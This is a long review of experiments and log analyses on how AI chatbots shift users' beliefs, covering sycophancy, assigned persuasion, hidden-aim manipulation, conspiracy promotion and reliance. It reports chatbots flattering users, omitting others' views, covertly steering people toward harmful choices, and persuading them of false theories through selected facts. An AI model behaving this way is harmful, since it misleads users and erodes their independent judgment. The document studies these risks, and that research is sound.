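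The three experiments included 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four dilemmas from the forum, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed these ratings compared with the critical ones.

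| Experiment | Feeling in the right (points) | Willingness to repair (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, reply in a warm or a machine-like style | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply presented as human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts. People discussing their own quarrel can draw on their memories of it, while people imagining a stranger's dilemma have little more than a short description and the reply. The live-chat experiment is therefore the best guide to what might happen to the founder. However, it measured only what people intended to do, and people who say they will apologise may not do so.

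### Confirmation or pull

Cheng and colleagues interpret these results as showing that sycophancy makes people surer they are right. That would be confirmation, but their design can't separate it from pull. Their preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), quotes the instructions for the live chat, which told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants gave no rating before the chat, and there was no neutral chatbot.

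The reported differences imply that people rated themselves at about 4.2 out of 7 after talking to the critical chatbot and about 5.2 after talking to the sycophantic one. If people would have rated themselves at 4.2 without any chat, the sycophantic chatbot raised their rating by a point and the critical one had no effect. If they would have said 5.2 anyway, the critical chatbot lowered their rating by a point and the sycophantic one had no effect. Their rating without a chat may well have been between the two, in which case each chatbot caused part of the difference.

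The comparison is still useful because the sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial assistants do. The live chat experiment therefore shows roughly what would change if an ordinary assistant took the other person's side, but not whether the founder would be better off not asking an assistant at all.

The sycophantic chatbot may have influenced users partly by leaving out the other person's side. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that it was less likely than the critical chatbot to mention the other person or consider their point of view. If an assistant never brings up why the friend stayed away, the founder keeps her one-sided account and now seems to have a second opinion supporting it.

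People also had trouble recognising one-sided advice. They called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. In the experiment that presented replies as human or AI, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI made no clear difference.

One of the three statements in the repair measure, "I should change certain aspects of myself", is close to a self-description. Cheng and colleagues averaged it with statements about apologising and making things better, so the result doesn't show whether people came to see themselves differently. To test that, researchers would need to have people rate their own traits, such as how forgiving they are, before and after the chat. Ratings from people who know them well would partly check these self-ratings, although friends can be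 wrong too.

### A voice conversation about feminism

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, found no link between sycophancy and changes of opinion. They asked 616 people in the UK to rate, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. Some participants then recorded their views without talking to an AI. The others spent about ten minutes in a spoken conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers either told the model to hold one of the two positions or gave it no instructions about its stance, and they never told it to persuade.

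Compared with the people who made recordings, those whose chatbot was assigned the view that feminism had not gone far enough moved 0.96 points toward that view. Those whose chatbot was assigned the opposite view moved 0.38 points the other way. The chatbot with no assigned stance also moved people 0.37 points toward "not far enough", which suggests a latent bias. People who had disagreed with that position moved further toward it.

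GPT-4o also argued differently depending on its stance. When it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it engaged with the stated reasons of 83 per cent of the people who disagreed. When it argued the opposite, it did so with only 25 per cent and more often hedged or changed the subject. Frantzi and colleagues think it argued better for the side its training favours, but they acknowledge that good arguments for the other side may be scarcer.

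A second model labelled almost every conversation as sycophantic, including 98 per cent of those without an assigned stance. Sycophantic conversations were no more likely to change people's opinions, but participants enjoyed them more, found them more persuasive and felt the chatbot agreed with them more.

This is weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect. If the three groups were about the same size, only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic. The estimate is compatible with an effect of about half a point in either direction, which is larger than the shift produced by the chatbot with no assigned stance. Frantzi and colleagues also didn't assign sycophancy at random. They found no clear sign that its effect depended on people's starting opinions, as it would if sycophancy hardened views on both sides, and the estimate was slightly in the direction of moderation. This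 doesn't support the escalation that the spiraling model predicts, though each conversation was short.

### How far the tasks explain the disagreement

Differences in task explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, but the studies also used different definitions of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues had the sycophantic chatbot tell people they were right and the other chatbot tell them they were wrong. Frantzi and colleagues counted a conversation as sycophantic if the chatbot did not really challenge the person, even if it raised objections but softened them until they were barely noticeable. Under that definition, a sycophantic chatbot could argue for the opposite position while praising everything the person said.

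The results largely agree when the chatbot's position is considered separately from its manner. In both studies, the position the chatbot took changed what people thought. When Cheng and colleagues kept the verdict the same and varied only the warmth of the reply, people's impressions of the AI changed, but their judgments of the conflict didn't clearly change. Frantzi and colleagues likewise found that an accommodating manner was associated with how people experienced the conversation, but not with their opinions.

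The task matters because it affects where the chatbot's position comes from. GPT-4o's training data included a great deal of writing about feminism, so it can lean one way whatever the user says. The data included nothing about the founder's friend, so an agreeable model will probably take its position from the founder. The same model could therefore pull her toward its own position in a political conversation and confirm hers in a personal one. How settled people's views are at the start may matter too. Opinions on feminism were very stable among people who didn't talk to the chatbot (their two ratings correlated at 0.94), while Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chat. An experiment could test these explanations by assigning the chatbot's position and manner separately for both kinds of question.

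### What people think of an agreeable assistant

People seem to like chatbots that agree with them, whether they are discussing quarrels or policy. In the live chat about real conflicts, people rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again for similar questions. But the other chatbot had condemned their behaviour, so it isn't surprising that they liked it less.

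Naveed and Fain made a gentler comparison, testing an "objective" version of GPT-5.4-mini against the ordinary model, a mildly sycophantic version and a strongly sycophantic one. The objective version judged claims on their merits and was instructed to stay respectful. In one study, 200 people discussed content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. In the other, 198 people wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about a noisy neighbour, then revised them after feedback from the AI.

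In the policy discussions, people rated the objective version 3.7 out of 5 for respect on average, compared with 4.5 for the strongly sycophantic one. They were also less satisfied with it than with any other version. The two sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one, possibly because the ordinary one was already very agreeable. In separate tests, a simulated user repeatedly pushed the models toward wrong answers. The objective version ended with the right answer 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary version 60 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version 9 per cent. Naveed and Fain call this mismatch between reliability and ratings the accuracy–approval gap.

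In the email task, the results could at least be assessed independently. People who used the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, while those who used the mildly sycophantic version added 7. Grades from a different AI model showed no clear difference in the quality of the final emails. The emails may have been too easy for better feedback to matter. Even when the feedback is pleasant, someone writing a complaint can also reread it to check that it mentions the headphones.

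The policy discussions help to interpret the results for personal conflicts, because people rated their opinions before and after, and the comparison chatbot was not told to oppose them. People changed their rating in about 37 per cent of discussions, with no clear difference between the four versions of the chatbot. Confidence fell in 14 per cent of discussions with the objective version and 4 per cent with the ordinary one, but the overall difference across versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. Much of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the critical chatbot's opposition. However, people may defend their own conduct more firmly than their opinion of plastic bags, so the comparison is only suggestive.

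Naveed and Fain also can't say why people rated the objective version lower, because its instructions changed both its tone and how often it agreed. If tone was the main reason, developers could make an assistant more candid without making it less popular.

### Advice with a hidden aim

An assistant can also give personal advice that serves someone other than the user. Shen and colleagues tested this in the experiment described earlier, in which people discussed everyday questions with GPT-4o. In four of the six conditions, the chatbot had a hidden aim and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The aim was harmful in two of these conditions and prosocial in the other two, and one chatbot in each pair also used a profile of the participant.

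A participant might say that she felt lonely and had no one to talk to. A chatbot with a harmful aim would try to make her depend on it, perhaps by presenting itself as the one place she could always turn to. One with a prosocial aim would offer support that left her independent. Before and after the conversation, she rated the statement that AI can provide emotional or mental health support. Other participants asked whether to put their career before their quality of life, or whether to start investing. Their chatbots might encourage them to overwork or to risk more money.

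Instructing the chatbot to pursue a harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that people's beliefs would shift in the harmful direction. This is clearer evidence than the quarrel experiments provide that a chatbot can move users toward a position, because the position came from the chatbot's instructions, not from the user. But the resulting belief wasn't always harmful. For example, someone who becomes more convinced that AI can offer emotional support may have learned something true. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation.

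The manipulation may not have needed much skill. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025) in which an assistant with only a hidden aim moved people toward harmful financial and emotional choices almost as effectively as one using explicit psychological tactics. If so, removing manipulative phrases from an assistant's answers would do little to protect users if the hidden aim remained.

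Models could predict some of the change in belief from the transcripts, but the correlation between predicted and actual change varied with the kind of conversation. GPT-4o's correlation was highest, at 0.54, when the chatbot had a harmful aim and the participant's profile. All four models had their lowest correlations, between 0.18 and 0.34, when the chatbot had a prosocial aim and the profile. Shen and colleagues suggest that obvious steering is easier to recognise. However, for three of the four models, the size of the errors didn't differ clearly between conditions.

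Adding participants' demographic details and personality scores barely improved the predictions. On average, GPT-4o's predictions of the rise in ratings were about 1 point too low on a 100-point scale, while a Llama model's were nearly 3 points too high. The typical error was much larger, at 20 points, so the predictions are too unreliable to show whether a particular user has been misled.

### Following the advice and feeling better

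*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether people act on an assistant's advice, conducted for the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 people to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with their health, career or relationships, or about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice.

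That figure needs discounting because 59.5 per cent of the hobby group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, although it had no instruction to give them any. Apparently, many people will say yes to this question after any friendly conversation, or will count something they already planned to do. The difference of 16 percentage points between the groups is better evidence of what the problem-focused advice added, but it still relies on self-reports.

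Even among participants who called their problem very severe, 62 per cent reported following the advice, and the rate didn't clearly depend on how much was at stake. Participants were more likely to follow advice about health (73 per cent) than about careers (65 per cent), with relationships in between (70.5 per cent). They chose their own subject, so the difference may reflect who picked each one. Health advice, such as taking a daily walk, may also be easier to follow than career advice, such as changing jobs.

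These figures don't measure overreliance, because a filter checked every message and replaced any that looked harmful. Without it, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. People may be less willing to follow advice that is plainly bad. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when its justifications were poor. This reluctance offers some protection against weak arguments, but not against a well-argued reply based on an incomplete account of the situation.

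Giving the chatbot personal information raised the share of participants who said they had followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. The advice may have suited them better or felt more sympathetic. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, provide some evidence for both explanations. They compared nine models' replies to the same questions with and without invented user profiles. On open-ended personal questions, the profiles made the models more emotionally validating but also more likely to question how the user saw the problem. When the question was whether the user was at fault, the models became more validating without becoming more critical. In debates, they became more open to the user's position.

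If these results hold for real users, knowing more about the founder might help an assistant challenge her plans for the company, but might only make its answer kinder when she asks who was to blame for the quarrel. However, the profiles were random combinations of traits and contained none of the history that a regular user builds up with an assistant.

Luettgau and colleagues found that following the advice didn't make people feel better in the long run. Discussing a problem temporarily lowered well-being, and there was no lasting difference from people who chatted about a hobby. By contrast, *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially when the subject was negative. The results could both be right, because the studies made different comparisons. Discussing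 a problem with a chatbot may be more pleasant than writing about it alone, but less pleasant than chatting about a hobby.

The lack of a lasting benefit also shows why feeling better is a poor test of personal advice. If the founder feels happier three weeks after following an assistant's suggestion, she may credit the suggestion. But she might have felt just as happy after a conversation about gardening. It took a control group to reveal that possibility, and she has only her own experience.

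## Studies that follow users over turns and weeks

A rating at the end of a conversation can't show when a person's view shifted or how long the change will last. The founder of the booking company might argue with her assistant about the patient-records law, change her mind after its second reply, and return to her original view within a month. If she consults it every week, she might also get into the habit of agreeing with it.

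### Who moves during a debate

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tracked both sides of a debate between a person and a model. They recruited 266 Americans and gave each person one of 50 everyday controversies, such as whether high schools should require community service. About a third read a statement opposing their opinion and could search the web. The others spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which had instructions to start on the opposite side. For half of the debaters, the model also had a profile with their background, personality and written opinion. Participants rated their agreement before and after, and the researchers had the model give a rating at the end.

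| Group | Average change in people (5-point scale, either direction) | Average change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Read an opposing statement | 0.75 | no debate |
| Debated the model | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debated the model with a profile | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The differences between the three groups of people could easily be due to chance. The model moved much more, and the gap between the two sides shrank by about half, from 3.5 points to 1.7. In 89 of the 166 debates, the gap closed mainly because the model moved, and in 36 mainly because the person did. (The three groups add up to 249 people, although the paper gives the total as 259.)

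This is model drift, and it fits the earlier evidence that assistants give way when users object. But GPT-4o was instructed to take its starting position, so some of its movement may have been a return to the more balanced answer it would normally give. The study didn't test this by including debates in which the user offered no arguments.

Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label every turn as a change of stance or no change, to find out when each side changed its position. Three of the researchers accepted about 90 per cent of the labels they checked. The chance of a change fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each turn for people and 1.1 points for the model, and both sides had mostly stopped changing stance by the twentieth turn. People therefore did most of their reconsidering early, though many ended with the stance they started with. However, only the longest debates include late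 turns, and people who argue for that long may be unusually stubborn. Also, a user who writes "fair point" may be conceding an argument without changing their mind.

Jiang and colleagues' detailed results don't support the claim in their abstract that personal stories were the most likely trigger of a change on either side. The model changed its stance after 40 per cent of the messages in which participants told a personal story, compared with 41 per cent for logical arguments and 40 per cent for appeals to emotion. The researchers examined the model's effect on people only among the 73 who had changed their opinion. In that group, a change most often followed questions about outside organisations or sources (83 per cent of the time). Replies that drew on a participant's own story were the most likely to be called persuasive (50 per cent), but one participant who called such a reply persuasive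 became firmer in their original view.

### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three much larger experiments on how far a chatbot can shift people's views when it is instructed to persuade them. The participants were 76,977 adults in the UK. Each talked to one of 19 models, which was instructed to argue for a particular side of one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

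On a 100-point scale, people who had these conversations ended an average of 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed with the model's side, the difference was 15.2 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

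Participants who only read a 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 shifted roughly two-thirds as far as those who had a conversation with the same model, so a view can move several points in the minute or so it takes to read one reply.

This also helps to explain why Jiang and colleagues found that people's views moved so little. Their comparison group had read an opposing argument too, so the study could measure only what debating added to reading. Debating added about 3 per cent of the length of the scale, almost the same as the 2.9 points that a conversation with GPT-4o added in the UK experiments. With just over 80 people in each group, an effect of that size is hard to distinguish from zero. The similarity may be partly luck, because Jiang and colleagues counted movement in either direction.

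### Many facts in a short time

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight sets of instructions, most of them based on theories of persuasion. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and similar techniques did less well, and two of them (appealing to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, a method from doorstep campaigning) did worse than the plain instruction.

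The researchers then counted the claims that a fact-checker could test. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. Information about the user added less than half a point.

Users can check claims like these one at a time, but not as fast as the model makes them. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, or about one every twenty seconds in a conversation of average length. Under the cost-of-verification rule, each claim adds to the effort of checking, while users lose almost nothing if they are wrong about a policy question in a survey.

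Some checking would have been worthwhile. Across all the conversations, 81 per cent of claims were accurate, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent when its instructions emphasised facts. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make information up, it became no more persuasive. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the researchers also found no link between persuasion and the number of inaccurate claims after accounting for the total number of claims.

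The advantage of facts may not hold for every model. The *Science* study tested mainly OpenAI and open models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared chatbots from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on immigration and the minimum wage. Instructions to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT substantially less persuasive.

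People may also be harder to move on candidates than on policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) tested chatbots that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that more than 2,000 people took part and that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. That is about a quarter of the shift Hackenburg and colleagues found among people who disagreed about a policy, although the countries, models and questions all differed.

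None of these figures measures the effect of ordinary help. An assistant tidying the founder's memo has not been told to win her over, and she may never ask for its opinion of the law. The participants were also paid volunteers. They kept talking longer than their fee required, but Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with a chatbot in everyday life.

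One of their results is relevant to ordinary assistants. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, although they were probably about the same size. A developer can therefore change how strongly an assistant influences its users by updating it without changing its name.

### What remains after a month

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their first experiment again a month later. One short conversation with GPT-4o had shifted their opinions, and between 36 and 42 per cent of that immediate effect remained, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4.

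Two measurements can't show the shape of the decline, which greatly affects how much drift builds up. Suppose the founder's assistant moves her 1 point toward its view every week, and each shift fades at a steady rate until 40 per cent is left after four weeks. The total then levels off at about 5 points, because old shifts fade about as fast as new ones arrive. But if each shift loses 60 per cent in the first few days and the rest is permanent, the total grows by 0.4 points a week, or about 20 points in a year. A third measurement after six months would help distinguish these cases. In practice, new shifts would probably also get smaller as the assistant ran out of new arguments.

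### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Unlike these political experiments, research on conspiracy theories can show whether a persuasive chatbot works better when it is right. It began with a 2024 experiment by Costello and others, in which people explained why they believed a conspiracy theory and a chatbot answered their reasons with evidence. Belief fell by 22 per cent, according to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025). In follow-up work, the effect disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade without giving counterevidence.

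Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether the same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. Because participants started with middling beliefs, they could move in either direction, and regression to the mean was an unlikely explanation for any change. A fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false.

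| Model | Belief shift when it argued for the theory (points) | Belief shift when it argued against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

GPT-4o promoted the theories about as effectively as it debunked them, with or without its safeguards. People also rated its arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them. The largest shifts, however, were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of those who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

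This is clear evidence of pull, because the chatbot's side was assigned at random. Most of GPT-4o's claims in support of the theories were accurate, and even in the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations, belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points. A user who checked each claim could have found nearly all of them true and still accepted a false conclusion, because the model had selected facts that supported the theory and left out their context.

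Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its misleading effect by about two-thirds and barely changed its debunking effect. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15 per cent of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because it presented evidence against it. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 per cent of the standard model's. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without being told to be accurate. It promoted the theory as instructed in only 21 per cent of conversations, and belief fell by an average of 14 points among people it was meant to convince.

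After the final ratings, participants who had heard the case for a theory learned that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The false beliefs were easy to reverse, at least when they were a few minutes old and the correction came with an admission of deceit. A founder whose assistant misleads her by accident isn't told that it has, and she may have built other beliefs on the false one by the time she sees the counterevidence.

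The benefits of debunking may also last for some time. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested debunking within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, conversations with a model lowered participants' belief in their own theories by about 7 points compared with conversations about an unrelated topic. A fixed list of the known facts lowered it much less. The model could evidently change beliefs without a large supply of facts, since almost nothing was known about the gunman in the Trump case and it relied less on evidence and more on questions and appeals for caution.

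The researchers later asked the same people about new events to see whether the conversations had changed how they judged conspiracy theories in general. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had discussed the first attempt with the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of suspecting that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. A month after the Kirk experiment, the conversations had no clear effect on suspicions about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, although general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower. Neither follow-up measured how much of the original 7-point shift remained.

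### Four weeks of help with fake news

Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for four weeks to see whether they would learn from a chatbot how to judge claims and so need it less, or merely accept its verdicts and perhaps need it more. In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web and was instructed to persuade them of the right answer. Afterwards, they rated the items again and then judged new ones alone.

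During conversations with the chatbot, people's accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points, and those who started with a wrong answer changed it 81 per cent of the time. But people didn't get better at the task. Between week 0 and week 4, their accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. Their accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

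Participants also agreed with the chatbot more often as the weeks went by. The rate rose from 20.9 to 28.5 per cent, according to the results section of the revised paper, which includes the statistical tests. A figure caption and the discussion give the starting value as 23.0 per cent, but that seems to be left over from an earlier draft, so 20.9 is the better figure to use. Signs of independent thinking stayed at about 7 per cent throughout, though Rani and colleagues counted these by looking for keywords and would have missed anyone who thought carefully without typing out their reasoning.

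Participants' growing agreement with the chatbot may have been reasonable. The researchers had removed the six news items that the chatbot got wrong in testing, so participants were learning to agree with an adviser that was almost always right. The study therefore can't measure overreliance. The habit of agreeing could still be risky, because a good record seemed to make people easier to mislead in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

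Rani and colleagues' design doesn't support their conclusion that the chatbot undermined people's judgment, because nobody did the same task for four weeks without AI. It supports only the weaker claim that the chatbot didn't improve people's judgment. The later items may have been harder, and people may have been bored or tired by the end of a 40-minute session. Tiredness would fit with accuracy falling more clearly at the end of sessions than at the beginning.

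Participants' written accounts of their own progress are also hard to interpret. Rani and colleagues sorted the participants into five types, including 27 per cent who came to believe that the AI was teaching them and 21 per cent who grew dependent on it. But the paper uses two participants as examples of more than one type, and it uses the same remark about being "fairly passive" to illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

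The chatbot's tactics may have mattered. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes before they got any help (a correlation of 0.46), and those whose chatbot gave the answer at the start tended to be worse (−0.31). If the tactics caused the difference, an assistant could make users better at checking claims by asking what they notice about a picture before saying it is fake. But the researchers tested many tactics and didn't assign them at random, so the chatbot might have asked more questions of people who already had good answers.

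### Ordinary use over months

No study described here has followed people's beliefs through months of ordinary use. Rani and colleagues came closest to measuring change over repeated sessions, but they chose the task, and their chatbot always tried to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues measured effects after a month, but only those of a single experiment. The research on slanted writing aids described earlier had a baseline from weeks before, but no later follow-up.

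Such a study would have to measure beliefs repeatedly in each domain. Programmers could state every month how likely they think a particular design is to cause trouble, and managers could forecast sales in a new market. People who ask about their relationships could rate how much they trust a particular friend. The researchers would also need a comparison group that used the assistant less or used a version with a different slant.

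That comparison would be hard to arrange. METR found that some software developers refused to work without AI even for pay, and 28 of the 105 people Rani and colleagues recruited dropped out within four weeks. Regularly asking participants about a friend might itself change how they think about the friendship. AI companies also replace their models every few months, so researchers could mistake a gradual change in the user for the effect of an update. They could address this by keeping one group on a fixed version of the model, but they would need help from the company that runs it.

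## Analyses of real conversations across domains

AI companies' logs record ordinary use across every kind of task, on a scale that no experiment could match. If the founder of the booking company uses one assistant all week, her account will contain her conversations about the failing test, the slow server, the memo, the German forecast and the quarrel. But she never rates her beliefs for the AI company, so researchers have to infer them from what she types.

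### Grading 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team rated three forms of disempowerment potential: a conversation might distort the user's beliefs about the world, lead them to hand over a moral judgment, or lead them to hand over a decision that ought to express their own values.

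To protect users' privacy, the researchers didn't read the conversations themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, leaving 110,233 (7.35 per cent). Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each of these for each form.

| Rating | Beliefs | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude gives accurate information and admits uncertainty | Claude helps the user work out her own values | Claude helps with technical or low-stakes tasks |
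| Mild | Claude lets a minor error pass | The user occasionally asks for its opinion | The user asks for direction on small decisions |
| Moderate | Claude endorses a questionable belief | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong | The user regularly hands over significant decisions |
| Severe | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | The user systematically defers to its moral judgment | The user hands over decisions in many parts of her life |

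Severe ratings were rare, at roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Mild ratings were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each form. Potential was higher when users were vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

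Opus gave the same rating as human labellers for 74 per cent of 50 conversations and came within one level for 96 per cent. The second figure offers limited reassurance because the scale has only four levels. An error of one level can move a conversation from mild to moderate, the threshold the comparison between domains depends on.

### Rates by domain

Sharma and colleagues estimated that about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with about 5 per cent of those on society and culture or on health, and less than 1 per cent of those on software. The chart in Anthropic's summary covers more domains and gives somewhat higher figures for the top three, but the order is the same. The table uses the chart's approximate values.

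| Domain | Moderate or severe potential (%) | Signs of actual harm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | 9.5 | 0.57 |
| Society and culture | 6.2 | 0.65 |
| Healthcare and wellness | 5.6 | 0.34 |
| Legal and government | 3 | under 0.1 |
| Business and finance | 1.2 | under 0.1 |
| Education and career | under 1 | under 0.1 |
| Software development | near 0 | under 0.1 |

The last column covers what the researchers call actualised disempowerment, in which the user's messages suggest that harm occurred. Across all domains, they found it for beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (roughly 720 in the sample) and for actions in 0.018 per cent (roughly 270). Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Others sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and later said they regretted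 it.

These rates are probably too low, because a user who later regrets a message may never mention it to Claude. They also don't show that beliefs are easier to distort than actions, because the two standards differ. A false belief counted if the user said she was convinced or had acted on it, even if she was delighted, while an action counted only if she also expressed regret or said that it didn't reflect her own judgment. The standard for value judgments also required regret or discomfort, which may be why the researchers found no cases.

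The ratings also combine pull and confirmation in different proportions. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by flatteringly agreeing with what users already believed, and it rarely made up false information. The first rate therefore mostly reflects confirmation. For value judgments, the researchers told Opus to ignore cases in which Claude mainly endorsed a judgment the user had already expressed, so the second rate should be closer to a measure of potential pull.

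### Does checkable work protect users?

Software is at the bottom of the table and relationships are at the top, partly because of the definitions. This order fits the hopeful expectation that users are safe where they can test the answer, but the table alone doesn't establish it.

Suppose that on Monday the assistant wrongly blames the founder's February code for a problem, and she believes it for three hours. The researchers told Haiku to discard purely technical work, including debugging. If the conversation got through anyway, Opus had instructions not to count incorrect code or wrong calculations as distorting beliefs, and to give purely technical help the lowest rating for actions. On Friday, the assistant tells her that her friend definitely doesn't respect her. Opus would count that as a potential distortion, because its instructions covered confident claims about what other people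 think. She may take a false belief from the assistant on both days, but only Friday's could raise the rate for its domain.

The definitions suit the study's purpose, which was to find out whether people lose touch with reality or with their own values. Few people would call a wrong count of the days in February disempowering. Sharma and colleagues also told Haiku to keep any conversation that showed distress or dependence, whatever the subject, so a programmer who said she couldn't function without Claude should still have received a rating. The low rate for software is reasonable evidence that such cases are rare there, but not that programmers seldom believe wrong answers.

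The researchers' test of the screening can't fill this gap. In 5,000 other conversations, Haiku discarded 11.7 per cent of those that Opus rated moderate or severe. But Opus applied the same exemption for technical errors, so a wrong diagnosis that Haiku discarded wouldn't have counted as a miss.

Among the domains that the definitions do cover, the ranking by rate of apparent harm doesn't very closely match how hard claims are to check. Society and culture had a slightly higher rate than relationships, even though a user can look up whether a conspiracy theory has been debunked but can't look up her partner's motives. People who want a theory confirmed may not look for evidence against it, even when it is easy to find. The rate for health is also hard to interpret, because the researchers treated medical questions as high-stakes, so a single confident endorsement of a dubious belief could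 be enough for a moderate rating.

As described earlier, the AI Fluency Index, Anthropic's other large analysis of Claude conversations, found that users were slightly less likely to question Claude's reasoning when it produced something like code or a document. By that measure, some of the conversations that look safest in the disempowerment study are among those in which people challenge the assistant least. The two results are compatible because the disempowerment study counts signs of risk to a person's beliefs and values, while the Index counts critical questions typed in the chat.

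Disempowerment potential doesn't measure belief change either. When Shen and colleagues compared transcript grades with people's own ratings, almost none of the grades tracked how far beliefs had moved. They used different grading schemes, and Opus may do better with extreme cases such as persecution fantasies. But nobody has compared its ratings with users' reports of what they believed before and after a conversation.

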